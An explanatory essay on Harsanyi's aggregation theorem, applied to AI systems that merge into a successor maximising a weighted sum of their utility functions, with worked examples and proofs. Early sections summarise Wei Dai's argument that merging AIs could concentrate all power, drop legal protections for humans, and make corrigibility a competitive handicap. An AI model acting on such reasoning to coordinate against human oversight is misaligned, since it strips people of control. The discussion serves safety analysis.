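# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and the weighted-sum goal of merged AI systems

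## What does it mean for AI systems to merge their goals?

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in welfare economics about how to combine several agents' preferences into one set. The economist John Harsanyi published it in 1955 as a contribution to social ethics. It is relevant to AI because of a July 2008 proposal by the cryptographer Wei Dai. He suggested on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, that two AI systems with different goals may do better by merging than by trading.

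In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) started with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of those costs but face higher agency costs, which are the losses a firm suffers because the people working in it have aims of their own.

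Dai wrote that two AIs face the same choice, but that merging may suit them much better. To merge, they create a third AI, the successor, which tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions, and then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. (A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it.) The successor has no private aims to police, so the perpetual agency costs disappear. Each original AI need only verify, while they build the successor, that it will optimise the agreed function. This check happens once, whereas trading partners keep paying for contracts as long as they trade. Dai thought the check much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running, though he offered no method for either.

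If that is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily, step by step, into a single agent that controls everything. Dai also described a variant for minds that can modify themselves, in which each rewrites its own goals to match the common function and a trusted third party verifies the change. That process might stop early, because once only two blocs are left, no third party remains to verify their merger.

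Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) to ask what it implies for people who work on AI safety. The economist Robin Hanson had compared humans in a world of far more capable machines to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees mostly need the locals to obey the law well enough to respect their property, so Hanson thought people should try to carry today's legal institutions into the AI era. Dai replied that machines able to merge their utility functions would not need law among themselves, and so would have no reason to maintain a legal system that also protected humans. He also argued that a corrigible AI, one that lets a human shut it down or change how it works, could hardly merge with an AI that is not corrigible or is corrigible in a different way. If merging confers a large advantage, developers under competitive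 pressure may not use a safety method that rules it out.

The size of the advantage is disputed. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that copies of one AI share the same values and so can ask each other for honest information, which employees with diverging interests often cannot do. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that his difficulty at large companies had been that the company's plan was too big and complicated for him to understand, not that he disagreed with its aims. Merging goals would not solve that problem. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims probably hurt firms more than such communication problems do, though Dai remained somewhat unsure. Dai's November 2025 list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, still includes the risk that AIs good at coordinating will concentrate resources and power.

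So far, the weighted average has been an assumption. The 2008 message contains no argument that the successor should maximise a weighted average of the two utility functions rather than, say, their product or the lower of the two. Harsanyi's theorem provides such an argument, but following it requires a few definitions.

### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

Suppose system A's goal is to map the sky and system B's goal is to preserve the genomes of living species. Four outcomes are possible. They can spend everything on telescopes (Telescopes) or everything on a genome archive (Archive). They can divide the money and share the computing facilities that both projects need (Split). Or they can fail to agree, in which case each keeps its own resources and uses part of them to guard against the other (Standoff).

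A likes Telescopes best and Archive least, but this ranking doesn't show how much A would give up to get one outcome instead of another. We can measure that from A's choices among lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each, such as a 60% chance of Telescopes and a 40% chance of Archive. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the method using pieces of fruit, and the same method works here. We assign 1 to A's best outcome and 0 to its worst, then find the probability at which A is indifferent between Split for certain and a lottery that yields Telescopes with that probability and Archive otherwise. If that probability is 60%, A's utility for Split is 0.6. Suppose the same procedure gives 0.3 for Standoff.

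These numbers were built from probabilities, and for that reason they average correctly. Take a coin flip between Split and Standoff. To A, Split is as good as a 60% chance of Telescopes, and Standoff is as good as a 30% chance. Substitute these, and the coin flip becomes a

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45

chance of Telescopes, with Archive otherwise. So its utility is 0.45, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the two outcomes. That average is the lottery's expected utility, and an agent that ranks all lotteries this way is an expected-utility maximiser.

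The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints was arbitrary. If we multiply all of A's utilities by 100 and add 20, Telescopes has utility 120, Archive 20 and Split 80. The lottery with a 60% chance of Telescopes now has expected utility 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 20 = 80, again the same as Split, and every other comparison between lotteries also stays the same. A's preferences therefore determine its utility function except for the choice of a zero and a unit, much as the same temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

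Any such change preserves the ratio between differences in utility, and these differences show up in behaviour, as Harsanyi (2008) points out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. For A, the step from Archive up to Split is worth 0.6 and the step from Split up to Telescopes is worth 0.4. The first step is larger, which means that A prefers Split for certain to a coin flip between Telescopes and Archive. Nothing comparable links A's numbers to B's. If Split scores 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, it does not follow that B gets more out of it, since each scale has its own arbitrary unit. Harsanyi was explicit that one cannot add different people's utilities until they are in the same units. A weighted sum multiplies each agent's utility by a fixed number, its weight, and adds the results, so the weights have to convert the utilities into the same units.

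Why suppose that an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility at all? In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that the assumption follows from a few rules about preference. In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk take from a 1967 paper by Jensen there are four of them:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent finds the first at least as good as the second, or the second at least as good as the first. It never lacks an opinion, though it may be indifferent.
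- *Transitivity*: if the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another, and that one at least as good as a third, it finds the first at least as good as the third.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which one the agent prefers. If A prefers Split to a coin flip between Telescopes and Archive, it still does when both options carry an extra 20% risk of Standoff.
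- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers a first lottery to a second and the second to a third, then some mixture of the first and third is better than the second, and some other mixture of them is worse. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it settles every choice.

An agent whose preferences obey these axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, and any agent that maximises expected utility obeys the axioms. The agent need not contain the function as a separate component. Critics of expected utility usually dispute the independence axiom.

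### Two agents on one diagram

With B's utilities measured in the same way, from 0 at Telescopes to 1 at Archive, the example looks like this:

| Outcome | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Telescopes | 1 | 0 |
| Archive | 0 | 1 |
| Split | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Standoff | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Each row is a utility vector, which lists the expected utility an option gives each merging agent. With two agents, a utility vector is a point on a plane, with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. Lotteries have utility vectors too. A coin flip between Telescopes and Split gives A an expected utility of 0.8 and B 0.35, which is the midpoint of the line segment between those two outcomes. Other probabilities give the other points on the segment.

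The feasible set contains every utility vector that the successor could bring about. If the successor can randomise, the feasible set in this example is a filled four-sided figure with the four outcomes at its corners. At most points in it, both agents could do better at some other feasible point. Standoff gives A 0.3 and B 0.4, and a coin flip between Telescopes and Archive gives each of them 0.5, but both do better under Split than under either of these. An option is efficient, or Pareto-efficient, when no other feasible option is better for one agent and worse for none. The efficient utility vectors make up the frontier, along which one agent can gain only if the other loses. In this example, the frontier runs in a straight line from Archive to Split and in another from Split to Telescopes.

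Efficiency rules out little besides waste. Telescopes is efficient even though it gives B the worst outcome on its scale. The successor needs a further rule to choose a point on the frontier, and a weighted sum is one such rule. With equal weights, Split scores 1.3, Telescopes and Archive score 1 each, and Standoff scores 0.7, so the successor chooses Split. If A's weight is three times B's, Telescopes scores 3 and Split scores 2.5, so the successor chooses Telescopes.

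### From social ethics to merging AIs

Harsanyi (1920–2000) was not writing about machines. According to *John C. Harsanyi*, a memoir by his former teacher Kenneth Arrow (2001), he escaped from a Budapest railway station in the last months of the war, as the Nazis were deporting his forced-labour unit to Austria. In 1950 he fled Communist Hungary, and he went on to study economics at the University of Sydney in Australia. He published his first paper on welfare in 1953, the year he completed his master's degree there, and was lecturing at the University of Queensland by the time the 1955 paper appeared. He shared the 1994 Nobel Prize with John Nash and Reinhard Selten for later work in game theory.

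Harsanyi took up a problem from the economist Abram Bergson. In 1938 Bergson had proposed that society's ranking of alternatives depends only on how well each individual fares in them. The ranking is given by a function of everyone's utilities that increases whenever any one person's utility increases. A huge number of functions fit this description. As Arrow describes it, Harsanyi's contribution was to notice that people and societies choose among lotteries as well as among outcomes that are certain. If both should be rational about risk in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, only weighted sums are left. William Vickrey had made much the same point in 1945, almost as an aside, and Arrow admits that it was easy to miss.

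Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, offered his aggregation theorem as support for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Whether it supports utilitarianism is still disputed. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that nothing in the theorem connects von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with well-being, and *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, by Hilary Greaves, defends Harsanyi against them. A merger of AI systems doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because the successor is meant to act on what A and B prefer, not to promote their well-being, and their utility functions represent exactly those preferences.

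The translation is otherwise simple. Karni and Weymark (2024) read the social preference in the theorem as that of a "social observer" who ranks lotteries on behalf of everyone. If the merging AIs replace the individuals and the successor replaces the observer, the mathematics doesn't change. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes half of this substitution, replacing the observer with an AI but keeping the individuals human.

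An important difference is that an AI can refuse to merge, whereas Harsanyi's individuals have no say in whether the observer judges them. In the example, B can count on 0.4 from Standoff, so it would never help to build a successor whose weights lead to Telescopes. Dai himself saw soon after his first message that the need for voluntary agreement is a problem for the whole scheme. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) argued that two expected-utility maximisers may be willing to merge only into a system that does not maximise expected utility.

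In the theorem, the Pareto condition links the successor to its makers by requiring it to share any preference that all the merging agents share. It is hard to see why A and B would build a successor that violated this condition, since both would expect it to pass over an option they both preferred. Applied to AI, Harsanyi's theorem is that if the merging agents and their successor are all expected-utility maximisers, and the successor satisfies the Pareto condition, then its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs.

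## Why must a successor that respects unanimous preferences maximise a weighted sum?

Agents can agree about two lotteries in several ways. They may all prefer the first, they may all be indifferent, or some may prefer the first while the rest are indifferent. A Pareto condition has to specify which of these agreements the successor must respect, and the signs of the weights depend on that choice.

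Suppose that there are finitely many possible outcomes and n merging agents. Write u₁, …, uₙ for the agents' utility functions and u₀ for the successor's, and assume that the agents and the successor all rank lotteries over the outcomes by expected utility. The conclusion of the theorem then has the same form in every version:

u₀ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

The numbers a₁, …, aₙ are the weights. The constant b only moves the zero of the successor's scale, so it affects no choice.

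| Condition | What it requires of the successor | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shared indifference | If every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the successor | Any sign |
| Shared weak preference | If every agent finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the successor | Zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto | Shared weak preference; and if, in addition, at least one agent prefers the first lottery, so does the successor | All positive |
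| Strict unanimity | If every agent prefers one lottery to another, so does the successor | Zero or positive, and not all zero, provided that at least one such pair of lotteries exists |

Conversely, a successor satisfies the condition in a row if it maximises a sum with the kind of weights given in that row's right-hand column. *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* (Pivato) combines the first three rows into one theorem, and *A note on affine aggregation* (De Meyer and Mongin, 1995) proves all four. Economists usually call the first condition Pareto indifference and the last one, confusingly, weak Pareto. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi relied on shared indifference in 1955 and, in a footnote, suggested adding a strong version.

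Shared indifference alone is a very permissive condition. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, points out that a successor with the utility function −(u₁ + … + uₙ) satisfies it. This successor is indifferent whenever all the agents are, but prefers the opposite of whatever they all prefer. Shared weak preference excludes it but still allows a successor that copies the first agent's utility function and ignores everyone else. Strong Pareto requires the successor to follow each agent's preference at least when all the others are indifferent.

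Strict unanimity does not restrict the successor when no lottery is better than another for every agent. De Meyer and Mongin give the example of two agents with exactly opposite utility functions, where the successor may pursue something that neither agent cares about. The condition also never applies if one agent is indifferent to everything. The successor could then minimise the other agent's utility without violating strict unanimity or shared indifference. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026), which uses this version of the theorem as a lemma, allows for such cases by putting a coefficient on u₀ too. When that coefficient is zero, the formula does not restrict the successor.

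The loophole disappears if there are two lotteries such that every agent strictly prefers the first to the second. This condition holds when two systems merge because both expect to gain, since each strictly prefers merging to staying separate. In the example from the previous section, A and B both prefer Split to Standoff.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gives a short argument that strict unanimity then implies shared indifference. Suppose that A and B are both indifferent between two lotteries, p and q. Mixing a small chance of Split into p and the same chance of Standoff into q makes both systems prefer the mixture with Split, so the successor must prefer it too, however small the chance. If the successor preferred q to p, a small enough chance would not reverse that preference. It therefore does not prefer q to p. The same argument with p and q exchanged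 shows that it does not prefer p to q either, so it is indifferent between them.

This also supports shared indifference against the objection that a successor does no harm by having its own preferences where its makers are indifferent. If such a preference has any strength, then in some choice it will outweigh a small benefit that all the makers want. According to the post, the objection does hold for a preference that only breaks ties.

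### A proof by hand

This example has four outcomes. Telescopes and Archive are the same as before, with utility vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the third, Wreck, an accident during the merger destroys everything both systems own, so A gets no map of the sky and B gets no archive. Wreck's utility vector is (0, 0). In the fourth, Duplicate, the systems divide the money but waste some of it by building separate computing facilities. We assume that Duplicate's utility vector is (0.3, 0.5).

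Now consider a lottery with a 30% chance of Telescopes, a 50% chance of Archive and a 20% chance of Wreck. A's expected utility is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and B's is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are exactly their utilities for Duplicate, so both systems are indifferent between Duplicate and the lottery. By shared indifference the successor is indifferent as well. Since it maximises expected utility, it follows that

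u₀(Duplicate) = 0.3 u₀(Telescopes) + 0.5 u₀(Archive) + 0.2 u₀(Wreck)

We may choose the zero of the successor's scale, so let u₀(Wreck) = 0. Then

u₀(Duplicate) = 0.3 u₀(Telescopes) + 0.5 u₀(Archive)

This is a weighted sum of A's and B's utilities for Duplicate. The weights are the successor's utilities for Telescopes and for Archive. If these are 2 and 1, Duplicate must be worth 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.1 to the successor.

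Split needs an extra step because its utility vector is (0.6, 0.7), and no lottery can have a 60% chance of Telescopes and a 70% chance of Archive. But a coin flip between Split and Wreck has the vector (0.3, 0.35), and so does a lottery with a 30% chance of Telescopes, a 35% chance of Archive and a 35% chance of Wreck. So half of u₀(Split) equals 0.3 u₀(Telescopes) + 0.35 u₀(Archive). Doubling both sides gives the weighted sum again, 0.6 u₀(Telescopes) + 0.7 u₀(Archive), which is 1.9 with weights of 2 and 1. If one of the systems liked some outcome less than Wreck, we would need to mix something into both sides of the comparison, but the calculation would be much the same.

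Comparing Telescopes with Wreck gives the sign of A's weight, because A prefers Telescopes and B is indifferent between them. Under shared indifference alone, the successor could still value Telescopes at −2, which would give A a negative weight. Shared weak preference requires the successor to find Telescopes at least as good as Wreck, so A's weight cannot be negative. Strong Pareto requires it to prefer Telescopes, so A's weight is positive. Comparing Archive with Wreck gives the sign of B's weight in the same way.

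The goal is a sum even though nobody assumed addition, and an example in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's exposition makes the reason fairly clear. Ann and Bob receive fruit according to a coin flip. In the first lottery, either both get a fruit they like or both get a coconut, the fruit they like least. In the second, one always gets a fruit they like and the other a coconut, and the coin decides who gets which. Each person has a 50% chance of the good fruit either way, so both are indifferent, and the Pareto condition requires the moral evaluation to rank the two lotteries equally. Ann and Bob benefit together in the first lottery and in separate branches in the second, so we can replace joint benefits with separate ones. Expected utility then adds these separate benefits, because it sums over the branches of a lottery, weighted by their probabilities.

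### Why not the minimum or the product?

A designer who worries about fairness might want the successor to care most about whichever system is doing worse. It could maximise the lower of the two utilities. Or it could maximise their product, which is small when either of them is small. Here is how these successors would value the options, next to one that uses weights of 2 and 1:

| Option | A's utility | B's utility | Weighted sum | Minimum | Product |
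|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescopes | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Archive | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wreck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicate | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Lottery (30%, 50%, 20%) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row contains expected utilities. For the minimum and the product, every result of the lottery has utility 0, so the lottery's expected utility is 0. Both successors prefer Duplicate to the lottery, although A and B are indifferent between the two.

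This quirk becomes harmful if we improve the lottery slightly. With a 35% chance of Telescopes, a 55% chance of Archive and a 10% chance of Wreck, A's expected utility is 0.35 and B's is 0.55. Both systems now prefer the lottery to Duplicate. The two successors still value the lottery at 0 and choose Duplicate, so each would override a preference that A and B share.

The designers could add a rule that makes the successor choose any option that all its makers prefer. One reply in the discussion of the LessWrong post grants that this rule would improve the AI, but points out that an AI with only this special case added would no longer maximise expected utility. Well-known solutions to bargaining problems also conflict with expected utility maximisation. Nash's solution, for example, picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains, and Peitler and Schlag note in *Putting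 Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024) that no social preference satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms always ranks that agreement highest.

### The general proof

The hand proof used some convenient outcomes, such as Telescopes, which is best for A and worst for B. A general proof cannot rely on such outcomes. Hänni gives a short general proof, adapted from one by the economist Peter Hammond.

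Suppose there are m outcomes. We can write each utility function as a list u of m numbers and each lottery as a list p of m probabilities. The expected utility is the dot product u·p, which we calculate by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

To compare lottery p with lottery q, an agent needs only the difference between them, d = q − p. Agent i prefers q if uᵢ·d is positive, prefers p if negative, and is indifferent if zero. The entries of d add up to zero because the probabilities in each lottery add up to 1. Conversely, any list of m numbers that add up to zero can be scaled down to a difference between two lotteries. We add a positive multiple of the list to the lottery that gives every outcome probability 1/m, choosing the multiple small enough that no probability becomes negative. We can therefore treat the Pareto conditions as conditions on directions,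 meaning lists of m numbers that add up to zero.

Shared indifference now means that if uᵢ·d = 0 for every agent i, then u₀·d = 0. We need to show that u₀ is a weighted sum plus a constant, which means it has the form a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b**1**, where **1** is the list of m ones. We can write u₀ as the closest list of this form plus a remainder w. Like the shortest line from a point to a plane, w is perpendicular to every list of this form, so its dot product with each of them is zero.

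The vector w is perpendicular to **1**, so its entries add up to zero and it is a direction. It is also perpendicular to u₁, …, uₙ, so every agent is indifferent to a move in the direction w. By shared indifference the successor is too, so u₀·w = 0. But u₀ is the sum of w and a part perpendicular to w, so u₀·w also equals w·w, the squared length of w. Therefore w is zero, and u₀ is a weighted sum of the agents' utility functions plus a constant.

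In the example with four outcomes, listed in the order Telescopes, Archive, Wreck, Duplicate, the only direction that leaves both systems indifferent is (−0.3, −0.5, −0.2, 1), apart from its multiples. It represents swapping the lottery for Duplicate, the comparison in the hand proof. Without Duplicate, there is no such direction, and any utility function on the remaining three outcomes is a weighted sum of A's and B's plus a constant. When no agent's utility function is a combination of the others', the theorem restricts the successor only if there are at least two more outcomes than agents. Any real successor would face far more outcomes than that.

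The linear-algebra step is a standard fact with several proofs. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, state that if a linear function is zero wherever every function in a list is zero, it is a linear combination of them. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) proves this by induction on the length of the list. The paper first proves the aggregation theorem for finitely many outcomes, then extends it to infinitely many.

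For the signs of the weights we need Farkas' lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities. Given some vectors v₁, …, vₖ and a target vector t, exactly one of the following is true:

- t is a sum of the v's with coefficients that are all zero or positive.
- There is a vector d for which every vⱼ·d is zero or positive but t·d is negative.

The sums with non-negative coefficients form a cone. If t lies outside the cone, a flat surface through the origin separates t from the cone.

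Let the target be u₀, and let the v's be u₁, …, uₙ together with **1** and −**1**. Including both **1** and −**1** allows the constant b to have either sign and ensures that the entries of any d in the second case add up to zero. In that case, every agent would find moving in direction d at least as good as staying put, but the successor would find it worse. Shared weak preference rules this out, so the first case holds, and u₀ is a sum of the agents' utility functions with non-negative weights, plus a constant. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) uses Farkas' lemma in the same way for a group formed from two smaller ones.

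Strong Pareto yields positive weights after one more application of the lemma. Pick an agent j, make −uⱼ the target, and add −u₀ to the v's. The second case would now be a direction that every agent finds at least as good and j finds better, but that the successor does not prefer. Strong Pareto forbids this, so the first case holds. After rearrangement it reads

t u₀ = uⱼ + c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ + b

where t and the c's are numbers that are zero or positive. If t is positive, we divide by it and have a weighted sum in which j's weight is positive. If t is zero, the right-hand side is zero for every outcome, so we can add it to the weighted sum we already have. This leaves u₀ unchanged and raises j's weight to at least 1. We do the same for each agent in turn, which gives n formulas for u₀, and take their average. Every agent has a positive weight in the average.

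Coulhon and Mongin doubted that positive weights always exist when some agents' utility functions are combinations of others'. Six years later, De Meyer and Mongin proved that they do, using an argument that separates two sets in a single step. The weights need not be unique in such cases, and the theorem guarantees only that at least one correct set of weights is positive. For example, if A and B had the same utility function and the successor adopted it, weights of ½ and ½ would describe the successor, but so would 2 and −1.

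### Where the proof uses each assumption

Coulhon and Mongin's proof uses the Pareto condition first and expected utility second. The Pareto condition requires the successor to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the original systems are, so lotteries with the same utility vector must have the same value for the successor. Its value for a lottery is therefore some function F of the utility vector. At this stage, F could be almost anything, including the minimum or the product of the utilities.

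The second step shows that F is linear. The agents and the successor all maximise expected utility, so a coin flip between two lotteries has a utility vector halfway between those of the lotteries, and the successor's value for the coin flip is halfway between its values for the lotteries. F at the midpoint of two utility vectors is therefore the average of F at those vectors. For other mixtures, F is the corresponding weighted average. A function with this property is a weighted sum plus a constant.

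The theorem requires the successor's own preferences to satisfy independence. A successor could calculate A's and B's expected utilities for a lottery and then take the lower of the two. Unlike the successor in the table, which applied the minimum to each outcome separately, this one values the original lottery and Duplicate equally, at 0.3. It satisfies shared weak preference and strict unanimity, but it violates independence and does not maximise a weighted sum. It is indifferent between Telescopes and Archive, since each scores 0. Mixing each of them half and half with Archive turns the first into a coin flip between Telescopes and Archive, which scores 0.5, and leaves the second as Archive, which still scores 0. Independence requires the successor to remain indifferent, but it prefers the coin flip.

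This preference is not obviously irrational, since the coin flip gives each system a chance and Archive gives A none. But accepting it means giving up the assumption that the successor maximises expected utility, and the Pareto condition alone does not imply that the successor maximises a weighted sum.

Continuity has a smaller role, which is to exclude successors such as one that ranks lotteries by A's expected utility and uses B's only to break ties. This successor obeys independence and satisfies strong Pareto, but no weighted sum represents it, because B's weight would have to be positive yet too small ever to outweigh anything A cares about. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, shows that even without continuity, if a rule has to cover all possible utility functions, there are weights such that the successor never prefers a lottery with a smaller weighted sum to one with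 a larger sum. However, the successor need not be indifferent when the sums are equal.

The Pareto condition also has to apply to lotteries. In the example, no two of the four outcomes have the same utility vector, so a condition limited to outcomes that are certain would not require the successor to be indifferent between any two of them, and the minimum would be acceptable. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers and economists who want to restrict the condition in this way, because they think people's agreement about a risky prospect matters less than how they actually fare.

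That restriction seems harder to defend for a merger. The agents decide whether to build the successor before they know how things will turn out, and they judge it by expected utility, so they have the same reason to want it to respect their unanimous preferences over lotteries as over certain outcomes. This assumes that the agents agree on the probabilities in each lottery, as A and B have so far.

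### Harsanyi's proof and its repairs

Harsanyi's own proof also worked with a function of the agents' utilities, but it had gaps. Border (1985), in *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem*, observed that it made implicit assumptions the theorem did not need. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, identify one of them as "independent prospects": for each agent, there are two lotteries between which only that agent has a preference. A and B satisfy this assumption, because only A has a preference between Telescopes and Wreck, and only B has one between Archive and Wreck. The assumption would fail if a third system joined whose utility was always the average of theirs, because that system would be indifferent whenever A and B both were. The general proof above does not use the assumption, though it does affect whether the weights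 are unique.

Coulhon and Mongin found Harsanyi's 1955 argument imprecise and the version in his 1977 book technically faulty. At one point Harsanyi multiplied a utility vector by a negative number and reasoned about the result, which may not be attainable. In the example, multiplying Duplicate's vector by −1 gives (−0.3, −0.5), which no lottery over the four outcomes yields. Coulhon and Mongin fix this by measuring utilities from a point inside the set of attainable vectors instead of from its edge. Small steps in opposite directions from that point then both stay within the set, so the argument works.

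Other economists proved the theorem in different ways. Zoltan Domotor published a new proof in 1979 and Peter Fishburn another in 1984, both very general, though Coulhon and Mongin describe Fishburn's as lengthy. Border used a separating hyperplane, the flat surface that also appears in the geometric picture of Farkas' lemma. In the early 1990s, John Weymark used a close relative of that lemma to work out the consequences of the weak and strong Pareto conditions. *Harsanyiʹs utilitarianism via linear programming* (Mandler, 2005) reduced the theorem to a simple linear-programming problem.

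De Meyer and Mongin's version assumes only that the set of attainable utility vectors is convex, so there can be infinitely many outcomes. It also has a use outside social choice. If possible states of the world replace the agents, essentially the same mathematics shows that a decision-maker who obeys certain axioms acts as if it had assigned a probability to each state, and these probabilities come from the weights.

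All these proofs concern a single merger with a given set of utility functions. If A's goals had been slightly different, the theorem would still have produced a weighted sum, but possibly with quite different weights. Amartya Sen objected that the theorem therefore does not derive utilitarianism, which uses the same weights whatever people want. Mongin answered with a version for a general rule that accepts any list of utility functions and returns a ranking of lotteries.

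His version also requires that the rule's ranking of two lotteries depend only on the utilities that the agents assign to those two lotteries. If the rule meets this condition, respects shared indifference and always produces an expected-utility ranking, and there are at least three outcomes, then it must use the same weights for every list of utility functions. These weights are unique up to a common scale factor. If A and B adopted such a rule before settling their final goals, it would apply the same two weights to whatever utility functions they later submitted, even if A had multiplied its own by ten.

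## What do the weights mean, and does the theorem fix them?

Multiplying A's utilities by ten leaves A's preferences unchanged, but it changes what a successor that keeps the old weights does. With the original utilities and equal weights, Split has the highest score, 1.3. After the change, Telescopes scores 10, Split 6.7 and Archive 1, so the successor builds only telescopes. Dividing A's weight by ten restores all the original scores.

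A weight therefore has meaning only relative to the utility scale it multiplies. We cannot say whether A and B have equal weights without a common scale, and the theorem does not provide one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that we can build the weights into the scales. If A's weight is 2 and B's is 1, we can double A's utilities and describe the same successor as maximising an unweighted sum. According to *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), the theorem could not guarantee equal weights unless the scales had cardinal meaning, that is, unless the size of the numbers were significant in itself.

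The successor's choices do not depend on how we scale anyone's utilities. In the proof by hand, the weights 2 and 1 were the successor's utilities for Telescopes and Archive, with Wreck at zero. That successor is indifferent between Archive for certain and a coin flip between Telescopes and Wreck, whatever scales we use for A's and B's utilities. The theorem implies that the successor trades off A's goal against B's at some rate, but it does not determine that rate.

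Philosophers disagree about whether such a rate amounts to a comparison of utilities between agents. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, John Broome held that the theorem presupposes these comparisons, and Richard Jeffrey held that they follow from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them. Harsanyi thought that a rational moral agent must act as if it made such comparisons, much as a rational gambler must act as if it had assigned probabilities. A merger needs no more than this, since the successor acts as if it knew how many telescopes a genome archive is worth, even if there is no fact of the matter.

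### When several sets of weights describe one successor

Fixing the scales does not always make the weights unique, as the example of two systems with the same utility function showed. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) states that the weights are unique exactly when no agent's utility function equals a weighted sum of the others plus a constant.

A and B meet this condition. But suppose, adapting an example of theirs, that a third system C joins, whose utility function is the sum of A's and B's. A successor that gives all three a weight of 1 maximises 2u_A + 2u_B. Weights of −1 for A, −1 for B and 3 for C give the same goal. We therefore can't tell from the successor's behaviour whether it serves all three systems or serves C at the expense of the others. In such cases the weights are a poor guide to how much influence each system has.

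The extreme case is two agents with exactly opposite goals, so that u₂ = −u₁. The weighted sum is then

a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ = (a₁ − a₂)u₁

which is just a multiple of the first agent's utility function. Weights of 100 and 99 produce the same successor as weights of 1 and 0. It pursues the first agent's goal completely, and the second agent's 99 buys it nothing. If the second weight is larger, the successor pursues the second agent's goal instead, and if the weights are equal it is indifferent between all outcomes.

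A and B would be in this position if Telescopes and Archive were the only possible outcomes, since B's utility would always be 1 minus A's. They would also have no reason to merge, because any gain for one would be a loss for the other.

### What each agent could get without a deal

Telescopes is efficient, but B would refuse to build a successor that chose it, because B does better in a standoff. This limits the weights that both systems would accept. The successor prefers Split to Telescopes when 0.6a_A + 0.7a_B is greater than a_A, that is, when A's weight is less than 1.75 times B's. It prefers Split to Archive when A's weight is more than half B's. Outside that range, one of the systems gets 0 and would have done better by refusing the merger.

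Every ratio strictly between 0.5 and 1.75 leads to Split, so in this example A and B need not agree on exact weights. In a more realistic case, they could divide the money in many ways, and different acceptable weights would lead to different divisions. A would argue for a high ratio and B for a low one. All these divisions are efficient, so efficiency gives no reason to choose one over another, and neither does Harsanyi's theorem.

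Choosing the weights is a problem for bargaining theory, which adds assumptions about fairness or about how the parties negotiate to single out one agreement, as Nash's product rule does. These theories usually consider what each party would get if the talks failed, which Harsanyi's theorem does not. If A became better at defending itself in a standoff, it could hold out for better terms even though neither system's goals had changed. Negotiated weights are therefore likely to reflect power as well as preferences.

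### Do the utilities measure welfare?

Working out how much each agent benefits from an outcome, and choosing weights that put those benefits in the same unit, could replace bargaining only if the utilities in the theorem measured benefit. Sen and Weymark object that these utilities only represent preferences over lotteries.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate Sen's point with an example in which a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. In one outcome, two people have five units of well-being each. In another, one person has ten and the other has none. Total well-being is the same in both, but the sum of utilities is about 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one, so an observer who maximises that sum prefers the equal outcome. This observer satisfies Harsanyi's conditions but is not a utilitarian. It is closer to a prioritarian, who gives extra importance to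 benefits for the badly off.

Weymark added that even the linear form depends on a choice of representation. Squaring positive numbers preserves their order, so we could describe A's preferences by the square of its expected utility. If we did the same for B, the successor would maximise a weighted sum of the square roots of these squares. Its choices would not change, so we should not read much into the linear form.

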